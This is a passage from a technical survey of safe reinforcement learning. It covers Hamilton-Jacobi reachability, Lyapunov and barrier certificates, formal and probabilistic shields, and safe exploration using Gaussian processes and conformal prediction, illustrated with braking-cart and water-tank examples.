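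where w is the disturbance. Repeat until the values stop changing, or until the steps cover the period of interest. Cells with a negative value are those from which the disturbance can force an accident whatever the agent does, and the rest are the largest safe set that the model allows. The best action in each cell comes out as a by-product, so the method also supplies a fallback policy. With infinitely short steps, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name.

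For the cart with brakes alone, this would recover the boundary d = v²/(2b). If the operator enters the braking as a disturbance that can take any value from 4 to 5, the second player always picks 4, and the boundary moves to d = v²/8.

The grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 51 points per variable, each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by 51, so two variables need 2,601 cells, three need 132,651 and four need about 6.8 million. A drone's position, orientation and rates of motion make up twelve variables, which need about 3 × 10²⁰ cells. Storing one four-byte value per cell would take more than a trillion gigabytes.

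Faster hardware lets engineers compute safe sets during a mission, but mainly for small systems. Previously, they spent minutes or hours computing a set beforehand and then looked values up. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a program for graphics processors that solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 0.22 seconds with 51, which is too slow for a robot that updates its controls 30 times a second. They acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For larger systems, they recommend splitting the problem into parts or having a neural network approximate V, which makes the result harder to certify. Other researchers compute reachable sets on compressed representations of camera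 images, where even the dynamics are a learned approximation.

The speed does make it possible to compute a new safe set whenever the model changes. Weekly and Bayen observe that the safety guarantee is only as current as the safe set, and suggest that a car could recompute its set as the road gets slippery. But someone still has to supply the program with a value for how slippery the road is. They have not yet compared a constantly updated set with a precomputed one as a safety filter under changing conditions, which they call the most direct test of their idea.

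### A Lyapunov function that needs no model

One Lyapunov method does without a dynamics model, by promising less. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with constrained MDPs, where the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit ξ. They assume a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Their Lyapunov function L gives each state a budget for the cost still to come, and under the baseline policy it satisfies

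L(x) ≥ c(x) + E[L(x′)] and L(x₀) ≤ ξ,

where c(x) is the cost in state x, x′ is the next state and x₀ is the starting state. In words, the budget at each state covers the cost there plus the average budget needed afterwards. Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality at every state also has an expected total cost of at most L(x₀), and so stays within ξ. A limit on whole episodes has turned into a separate check in each state, which is what Lyapunov functions are good for.

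The method uses the baseline's unused allowance to look for a better policy. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 2, and an episode lasts 30 steps on average. The simplest version spreads the spare 3 units evenly, which adds (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1 to the budget per step. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within the budget in every state, makes that policy the new baseline, and repeats the process. Chow and colleagues prove that if the baseline meets the limit, so does the policy that replaces it.

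That proof covers only the planning version of the algorithm, which uses the true transition probabilities. The learning versions need no model and instead use neural networks to estimate the expected costs from experience. They keep the planning version's properties only if the estimation errors are small, which the method does not guarantee.

Chow and colleagues tested the learning versions on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while crossing obstacles at most once, or at most five times, on average. Noise replaced 5% of its moves with random ones. Once the algorithms had found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe, while the standard method, which adjusts a penalty on crossings, broke the limit more often during training. The result is encouraging, but the researchers made the task harder by starting from a randomized policy, so the algorithms first had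 to find a safe one. The experiment therefore did not test an agent with a safe baseline from the first episode, which is the case that matters for safe exploration.

This is also a weaker kind of guarantee because, as Kushwaha and Biron stress, a limit on expected cost does not keep every run inside a safe set. A barrier function with a correct model of the dynamics would have kept the agent off the obstacles altogether.

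### What an estimate takes away

Guerrier and colleagues observe that basic barrier functions need prior knowledge of both the agent and its environment. In practice, engineers have estimates. The damage can be worked out from the barrier condition. Let the filter use an estimate of dx/dt that is wrong by at most e. The true rate of change of h can then fall short of the calculated rate by up to

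‖∇h‖ × e,

where ‖∇h‖ is the size of the gradient. The filter can allow for this by requiring the calculated rate to be at least −α(h) + ‖∇h‖e.

For the cart, a filter that assumes b = 5 may be wrong about the deceleration by 1 m/s². The corrected condition is u ≥ 5(1 − κh/v) + 1. At the edge of the supposed safe set, where h = 0, this requires braking at 6 m/s², but the maximum in the model is 5, so no available action satisfies it. Adding a margin to the condition is therefore not enough. The safe set must also shrink to the states from which braking at 4 m/s² would suffice.

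Model error weakens Lyapunov guarantees in a similar way. The calculated decrease in the Lyapunov function V must exceed the most that the error could add to V. Near the target the decrease is tiny, so a fixed error per step will outweigh it. The proof then shows only that the system reaches some neighborhood of the target.

Alan and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how far a system can stray when its actuators don't do exactly what they are told. They assume a known limit δ on the error in the action and add a term to the filter:

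L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε,

where a smaller ε means more caution. With constant ε and α(h) = κh, the guarantee becomes h ≥ −εδ²/(4κ) in place of h ≥ 0. Their simulated pendulum had errors in its torque of up to 0.75 newton-metres. The ordinary filter let it leave the safe set by a wide margin. The modified filter kept it inside, although the theorem promised only that h would not fall below −0.1.

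They then tested the method on a full-size truck following another vehicle. As with the cart, errors that the model had left out, here in the truck's braking, degraded the ordinary filter's safety guarantee. To correct for this, the researchers had to measure the errors and add the extra term. The new filter braked earlier and harder, and met the safety requirements in their experiments. The theory also assumes that the controller can always command more force, which is false for a cart already braking at its limit. And because the theory only guarantees that the system stays in a slightly larger set, the guarantee is of little use if the added region lies behind a wall.

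How much of a guarantee survives depends on what the engineer knows about the error:

| Knowledge of the dynamics | What the certificate proves |
|---|---|
| Exact dynamics | The system never leaves the safe set |
| An estimate with a certain bound on its error | The same for a smaller safe set, if some action always meets the stricter condition |
| An estimate with an error bound that holds everywhere with probability 1 − δ | The same, with probability at least 1 − δ |
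| An estimate with no error bound | A fact about the model, and nothing about the machine |

The bound in the middle two rows has to cover every state the agent might enter, including those it has never visited. Measurements alone can't provide such a bound, so methods that learn the dynamics inside a certified region also assume the dynamics are smooth.

### Where the field stands

According to Kushwaha and Biron, research has moved decisively since 2017 from methods that use a dynamics model to methods that don't. Since 2022 the busiest area has been combining Lyapunov and barrier functions in one quadratic program. Ames and colleagues explain that the program treats safety as a strict constraint and progress towards the target as a constraint it can relax, with a penalty, when the two conflict.

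Most of the open problems that Kushwaha and Biron list result from limited knowledge and limited actuators. With barrier functions, the quadratic program may have no solution, as with the cart above, or the filter may cause a deadlock, where a robot stops safely in front of an obstacle and never gets around it. With combined methods, there may be no action that satisfies both conditions once the model is uncertain. A Lyapunov certificate may not remain valid when a neural network approximates it, or when the agent meets states unlike those in its training data. Systems with many variables, or with states that the sensors only partly reveal, remain the main obstacle for all three.

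The move away from models makes the problem of validity worse. Kushwaha and Biron describe a method by Chang and colleagues from 2021 that trains a neural network to act as a Lyapunov function. Without a model, the method estimates how fast V is changing from the agent's own movements, as

(V(x′) − V(x))/Δt,

where Δt is the time between the two states, and penalizes the network wherever V is rising. A low penalty means that V fell at the states in the sample. It leaves open what V does in between them, and since each estimate comes from an actual movement, the agent has to visit a state to learn that V rises there.

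## Formal shields computed from a finite model

A shield is a safety filter computed from a model with a finite number of states. Its designer supplies the model, which specifies where each action might lead, and a logical safety rule. Formal verification software, which proves properties of programs and machines, then checks all the states and works out which actions to allow in each. The agent therefore doesn't have to visit a state to learn that it is dangerous. Goodall and Belardinelli use the word "shield" more broadly, for a filter that hands control to a backup policy. Computer scientists first designed shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them for agents that learn.

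### From a safety rule to a table of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and must learn to keep the water warm using little energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

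The designer starts with a finite model of the water level. In the model, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The model can leave out energy use, which does not affect safety.

Next comes the rule, written in temporal logic. With G for "always" and X for "one second later", part of it reads

G(level < 100) and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

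The second clause requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. Software turns the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how long the valve has been in its current position and registers any violation.

Combining the model with the automaton gives a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent sets the valve. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how a computer solves such a game. The computer first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then works backwards from them, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, marking each state from which the environment can force the game into one already marked, until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states are the safe set, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

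Near the top of the tank, the level rises by at most 2 litres per second. The tank may overflow from a level of 98 or above if the valve has to stay open for one more second, and from 96 or above if it has to stay open for two. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain away, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4.

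The resulting table lists, for each state, the actions that keep the game inside the safe set whatever the environment does next. A pre-shield gives the agent this list before it chooses. A post-shield lets it choose freely and replaces any action not on the list, which works with any learning algorithm but can mislead the learner about which action led to a reward. If the agent proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed, the reward that follows comes from keeping it closed. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a policy trained under a post-shield may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

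Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent learned. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to supply those inputs.

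### What the model must not leave out

The tank's shield is safe in any environment that behaves as the model allows. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that could happen. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the game Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent automatically wins if the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee does not cover that case. A more cautious model restricts the agent more. With an assumed maximum inflow of 10 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 69 litres.

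A model can also become wrong. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues point out in *Fear Field* that shields cannot guarantee safety after a significant change in the dynamics until someone updates the shields' model. Like other written rules, shields also depend on sensors. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

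Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable, for much the same reason as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

### Accepting a small risk

The game treats an unlikely event in the same way as a likely one. If a freak gust could blow a drone into a building from anywhere on its route, no action is safe and there is no shield to compute. Probabilistic shields therefore use the transition probabilities. Let p_h(s) be the best achievable chance of staying out of the unsafe set for h steps, starting from state s. It is 0 if s is unsafe. For other states p_0(s) is 1, and

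p_h(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The shield allows action a if

Σ T(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′) ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is the risk the designer will tolerate.

Suppose the cart brakes and has a 2% chance of skidding. Its best chance of staying safe is 0.5 if it skids and 0.99 if it doesn't. Its best overall chance of staying safe after braking is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so a shield with θ = 0.05 allows the action. If no action passes, the shield can allow the safest one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to that of the safest alternative.

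Tolerating some risk can help the agent learn. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a wind that had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. When the shield allowed no risk, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With risk limits of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings, keeping a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk.

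### Small risks that add up

At every step, the formula assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose one action has a 5% chance of a crash, another is harmless, and θ is 0.05. The shield allows the risky action every time, so the risk adds up as it did with repeated crossings of the worn bridge. Koenighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because shields that take past risks into account tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

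*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield can't always both keep the probability of disaster within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose a harmless action or one that always ends in disaster. The overall limit is a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action on only one side is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always ends in disaster. When the agent is on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. Blocking the disastrous action on either side interferes with a safe policy, but allowing it on both sides lets the unsafe policy exceed the limit.

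Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. One shield assumes the worst about every branch the agent did not take. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. They also build safe shields from logs of past runs. These shields permit more actions as the logs grow, though a permissive shield can need a very large log.

Another solution is to make the agent commit in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a violation budget, which starts at the overall limit. Before each action, the agent assigns part of this budget to every state that might come next. The probability-weighted average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget, and an unsafe state must always be assigned 1. With a budget of 5%, taking a 5% risk of a crash leaves nothing,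 so the agent must avoid all risk from then on. Taking a 2% risk leaves about 3.1%. In the coin-toss problem, the agent has to decide which side gets the budget before the coin lands.

### Probabilities estimated from data

These calculations use exact probabilities, but an operator usually has only counts. If the cart skidded in 4 of 20 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of skidding runs from about 6% to 44%. With 400 skids in 2,000 trials, it runs from about 18% to 22%. An interval MDP gives each transition such a range instead of a single probability.

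When the data give only a range for each probability, a robust shield uses the least favourable values in these ranges and an optimistic shield uses the most favourable. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. The robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while the optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. A shield based on a single best estimate ignores the width of the range, so it would treat 4 skids in 20 trials the same as 400 in 2,000.

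The robust shield's guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once. To be 95% confident about 1,000 transitions, the designer can make each interval wide enough to be wrong at most 0.005% of the time. Data can't prove that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 trials without a skid, a 95% interval still allows a skid probability of almost 0.4%. The designer must therefore either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

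### Learning the probabilities during training

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an agent that starts without a model. Software builds an abstract MDP from records of the agent's exploration and computes the shield from that MDP. The first trials therefore take place before a shield can be computed.

Adaptive probabilistic shielding, a method from August 2026, starts with more information. The designer knows the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each state and action, but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, the software uses the transitions it has counted to update its intervals for these probabilities and compute a new shield. The standard version uses a robust shield that looks 100 steps ahead with a risk limit of 5%. Its intervals need less data than statistically guaranteed ones, but they have no stated probability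 of containing the true values.

The developers tested the method on five small simulated tasks, with between 202 and 2,000 states:

- An aircraft avoids another plane that changes altitude at random.
- An ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it.
- An agent heads for one of several goals without falling into sinkholes.
- A traveller at a crossroads chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one.
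- A vehicle visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

They ran each setup 100 times. For comparison, they trained an unshielded agent that lost reward for each violation and an agent with a shield based on the true probabilities.

In most tasks, the agent with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe. In the gravity task, its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.35. The penalty for crashing had not outweighed the more frequent rewards. With the true probabilities, the final policy was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4% and earned 8.27. Not knowing the probabilities therefore reduced the agent's reward by more than half, but did not make it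 less safe.

The aircraft task went less well, with the final policy unsafe in 8.3% of episodes despite the 5% limit. The shield relied mostly on its fallback rule, which applies when no action appears to meet the limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and repeated visits narrowed the intervals for that route. Less familiar routes still had wide intervals, so they looked more dangerous. The robust shield therefore kept the agent on the imperfect route, even though a safer one might have existed.

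The start of training is also a weak point. With no data, a robust shield classifies nearly every action as unsafe, so it mainly uses its fallback for the first 1,000 episodes. During this period, it can't certify that the agent's actions meet the limit.

### How far ahead to look

Koenighofer and colleagues explain why probabilistic shields usually look a limited number of steps ahead. Given unlimited time, an event with even a tiny fixed chance at each step will eventually happen, so an unlimited lookahead would make the shield almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. They suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life. The adaptive method's results show how much this choice matters:

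| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road once and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead improved safety somewhat but reduced reward. The aircraft's episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead made no difference.

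A designer can't tell whether a shield looks far enough ahead without knowing how long an action's consequences can take to appear. Testing may not reveal that the lookahead is too short, because a shield that looks 75 steps ahead may seem to work well in every test that ends after 50 steps.

### Random actions outside the shield

A robust shield blocks both actions that the data show to be dangerous and actions with too little data. If the agent never tries a blocked action, that action's interval never narrows and the shield may block it forever. The adaptive method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When these random choices were restricted to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found an acceptable route. In the predator and gravity tasks, this kept the agent from finding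 better routes.

This brings back the ε-greedy rule's steady risk of dangerous actions. The agent takes an average of five unprotected steps in a 100-step episode. The developers aim for few violations during training and accept that some may be unavoidable. Their method suits tasks where occasional accidents are tolerable. If even one accident is intolerable, the information about blocked actions has to come from another source.

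### Sampling first, or generating the model

One alternative is to collect the data in a simulator before training begins. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) provided strict guarantees for agents whose safety-relevant dynamics are known. The robust version from June 2026 replaces the known probabilities with intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy their shield permits meets the overall limit, with a stated confidence in the intervals, which was 95% in their experiments.

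They still need a simulator that can sample every action in every state, a finite description of everything relevant to safety, and either the transition graph or a minimum transition probability. In their version of *Pac-Man*, leaving out the coins reduces the model to 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state and action, the most they used, this takes over 90 million samples for each available action. Many of these samples move Pac-Man towards the ghost, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

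The experiments compared this robust shield with one based on single best estimates. With small or moderate samples, the best-estimate shield often earned high rewards but failed to meet the safety requirement. The robust shield met it in all six tasks, though with too little data, sometimes no shield could be constructed. The tests are weaker evidence for the guarantee than the proof is, because they were fairly undemanding. Four of the six tasks required only half of all runs to stay safe, and each evaluation used 15 episodes. A policy that fails 10% of the time has about a one in five chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure.

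*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) addresses the practical work of building a model. Its MiniGridSafe software creates small grid worlds with slippery tiles or opponents and automatically generates a matching formal model. A companion library, TempestPy, computes the shield and connects it to standard learning programs. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shields that limited risk to 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling in throughout training. In another world, the shield was computed for the worst-case behaviour of an opponent. The shielded agent learned to reach its goal while avoiding capture, but the unshielded one never learned to evade its opponent effectively.

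The model matches the world here because the same software generates both. For a real warehouse, someone would have to write the model and check it against the building. The user also has to supply the safety rule. TempestPy handles only small models because it represents every state individually. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

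The designer also has to divide continuous quantities, such as the cart's distance and speed, into cells. Suppose one cell covers distances of 10 to 11 m and speeds of 9 to 10 m/s, and the brakes deliver 4 m/s². A cart at 11 m and 9 m/s can stop in about 10.1 m, but one at 10 m and 10 m/s needs 12.5 m, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe states, but the model then needs many more cells, as with the grids for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

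## Learning the dynamics without leaving the safe set

A designer who builds a shield for the cart has to know beforehand how well its brakes work. If nobody knows, and no simulator is accurate enough to tell, the agent can measure the brakes itself on the real machine. To do this safely, it follows a loop:

1. Start inside a small safe set that the operator already trusts.
2. Fit a dynamics model that gives a range for each prediction as well as a best estimate.
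3. Take only actions that are safe for every value in the range.
4. Use the new measurements to narrow the ranges, work out the larger safe set that results, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the operator knows only that the cart's braking deceleration b lies between 3 and 6 m/s². In the worst case, a cart moving at 10 m/s needs 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 m to stop, so at that speed the agent must stay at least that far from the wall. It practises stopping from further back. Once its measurements have narrowed b to between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance falls to 10²/(2 × 3.8) ≈ 13.2 m. The agent can then drive at 10 m/s up to 3.5 m closer to the wall, and it has learned this without entering that strip at full speed.

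Planning with the best estimate instead of the worst case could end in the same crash as the barrier filter that overestimated the brakes.

If the ranges are too narrow, the agent will take unsafe actions that it has calculated to be safe, and if they never shrink, it will stay where it started.

### Ranges from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. For every input it gives a mean, which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. A formula called the kernel determines how much a measurement at one input z reveals about another input z′. A common choice is

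k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the standard deviation before any data arrive and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably.

Suppose the cart's braking may vary along the floor. The operator sets the mean to 4.5, s to 0.75 and ℓ to 5 m, so that a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from 3 to 6, as before. The agent then measures b at one spot and gets exactly 4. The ranges elsewhere become:

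| Distance from the measured spot | Range for b (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| 5 m | 3.0 to 5.4 |
| 15 m | 3.0 to 6.0 |

One measurement settles the matter nearby and says nothing about the floor 15 m away.

Two standard deviations is only a convention. For a guarantee, the true function has to lie within β standard deviations of the mean at every input and after every update, with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

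β_n = B + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the size of the measurement noise and γ_n is the most that the measurements could reveal about functions of this kind. B limits how complicated the true function can be. Technically, it bounds the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on different points. Building a sharp change takes large weights, which give a large norm. The user has to supply B before the agent has collected any data.

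### Ranges from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range, whatever kind of model it is. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe the most common version. The user sets aside n measurements that played no part in fitting the model, works out the model's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. The range for a new prediction is the prediction plus or minus the error in position

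⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 measurements and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error, and the true value falls inside the range with a probability of at least 95%.

This method needs no kernel, no B and no smoothness. It assumes that the new case and the set-aside cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. Exploration tends to break this assumption, because the agent deliberately goes to places unlike the ones it has measured. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so if 3% of stops happen on ice, a 95% range can be wrong for every one of those stops. A failure rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 set-aside measurements, which is 999,999 for a one-in-a-million rate.

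Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, point out that a robot easily violates exchangeability when it keeps collecting data and refitting its model. They use an adaptive version, which replaces α with a value that changes at every step:

α_{k+1} = α_k + r(α − e_k).

Here r is a step size, and e_k is 1 if the last error fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers α_k, which widens the next range. This helps against gradual drift, but the correction comes one step after the miss, which is too late if the miss led to a crash.

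In their experiments, using a range made training much safer. In one, a simulated agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, starting from a physics model with the wrong masses and pole length. A barrier filter that treated the learned model as exact kept the system inside the safe set throughout training in 19 of 100 runs. When the filter added the conformal range as a safety margin, all 100 runs were safe. On a simulated quadrotor with the wrong mass and an unmodelled wind, the margin raised the number of safe runs from 0 to 98. The theory alone would not predict results this good, because its 2% failure rate applies to each step and a run has many steps.

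Ma and colleagues handle many steps by treating each trajectory as a single data point, scored by its largest weighted error. They then compute all the states that a policy could reach with errors up to that size. Their guarantee covers the policy that training produces, so it doesn't by itself make the training safe.

### A proof of safe learning

Berkenkamp and colleagues turned the loop into an algorithm with a proof, using Lyapunov functions to define the safe set. The dynamics f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the action, are the sum of a known model from physics and an unknown error. In keeping with the researchers' view that safe learning is impossible without assumptions, the algorithm needs five things beforehand:

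- The known part of the dynamics, called the prior model.
- The Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.
- A calibrated model of f, whose mean μ_n and standard deviation σ_n satisfy ‖f − μ_n‖ ≤ β_nσ_n for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A Lyapunov function v, for which they suggest the energy of a mechanical system or the expected future cost.
- A starting policy that works in some small region around the target.

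Each round begins by working out the highest value that v could have after one step:

v(μ_n(x, u)) + L_vβ_nσ_n(x, u).

The first term is v at the predicted next state. The second is the most the prediction error could add to v, because L_v limits how fast v changes.

The algorithm then checks whether this worst case is lower than the current v. It can't check every state, so it uses a grid and requires v to fall by more than L_Δv · τ at each grid point. Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and

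L_Δv = L_vL_f(L_π + 1) + L_v,

where L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the policy change. If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.03. This margin covers the gaps between grid points. The largest level set in which every grid point passes becomes the new safe set, and the first main theorem shows that it is a true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

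Finally, the agent explores by trying the state-action pair with the widest range among those whose worst-case next state is still inside the safe set. The action doesn't have to lower v, as long as the current policy can bring the system back from the state it leads to.

A second theorem covers exploration. With Gaussian processes and a known B, the agent never leaves the true region of attraction while it collects data. After a finite number of measurements, it has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that knows, to within a small tolerance ε, how each action in its safe set affects v. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, although measurements may be noisy, and that the agent can reach any state in the safe set to measure there.

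They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back once it leaned past a certain angle, and the prior model used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown substantially, a neural network policy performed much better than the starting policy, and the pendulum had never fallen.

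The proof doesn't quite cover the experiment. The theoretical β_n made learning slow, so the researchers fixed it at 2, which gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately but not for all states together. The practical version also drops the guarantee of full exploration. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, although this algorithm can do the calculation between trials.

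### A patch of ice

Suppose the last 5 m of floor in front of the wall are covered in ice, where b is 1. The agent has practised on the rest of the floor and narrowed its estimate of b to between 3.8 and 4.2. Approaching at 10 m/s, it starts braking 13.2 m from the wall, which would be enough to stop in its worst case of b = 3.8. It slows to 5.9 m/s over the first 8.2 m, then reaches the ice and hits the wall at 4.9 m/s.

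As with the wet patch, the agent applied measurements from one part of the floor to another, and what permitted this was the smoothness assumption. If b can change by at most L per metre, a measurement of at least 3.8 at one spot implies that b is at least

3.8 − Lx

at a distance of x metres. With L = 0.1, a measurement at the edge of the ice would guarantee braking of at least 3.3 m/s² all the way to the wall. But if b falls from 4 to 1 within 10 cm, the true L is 30. A measurement then guarantees nothing beyond about 13 cm.

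The Gaussian process fails in the same way. It gives a range of 3.7 to 4.3 one metre from a measured spot, but the true value on the ice is about 20 standard deviations below the mean. More practice on dry floor would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

With the right L, the cart could still explore if the operator also knew that b was never below 1. At 0.5 m/s, it would stop within 12.5 cm even on ice, so it could creep forward and map the floor piece by piece. A sensor that measured the floor's shine might be better still. Braking could vary smoothly with shine even though it jumps with position at the edge of the ice, so whether the dynamics are smooth depends partly on which variables the designer puts into the state.

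Jumps are also common in machines that touch things. For a walking robot, the dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands.

### What later proofs relax

Three later algorithms allow randomness in the dynamics and do without a given Lyapunov function. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, both limit the expected cost of each episode. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, instead keep every state within fixed limits and remove the need for resets. All three still assume smooth dynamics with a known B, and all three still need somewhere safe to start:

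| Algorithm | Safe start | What stays safe, with high probability | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A policy that works in a small region | Every state | Not needed, if the agent can reach any state in the safe set |
| As and colleagues | At least one policy within the cost limit | The expected cost of each episode | After each episode |
| Vignola and colleagues | A prior model good enough to identify a safe policy | The expected cost of each episode | After each episode |
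| Prajapat and colleagues | A region where the agent can remain and move about at will | Every state | None |

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit for every model inside the ranges. During the first phase, it ignores the task and picks the accepted policy whose path is the most uncertain. It does this because the best policy may lie outside the current safe set, and an agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to add that policy to the set. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximizing reward.

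In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the mean prediction did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than the versions without it achieved.

The proof requires a number of episodes that grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. It also assumes Gaussian noise, which has a tiny chance of pushing the system into any state, so a cost limit of exactly zero would usually leave no policy safe enough to start with.

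Checking every model inside the ranges is impossible in practice, because there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues draw M random models from the Gaussian process and apply the cost limit to each of them. They also lower the limit slightly to cover the gap between the samples and the truth. Their proof needs at least one sample to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

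M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

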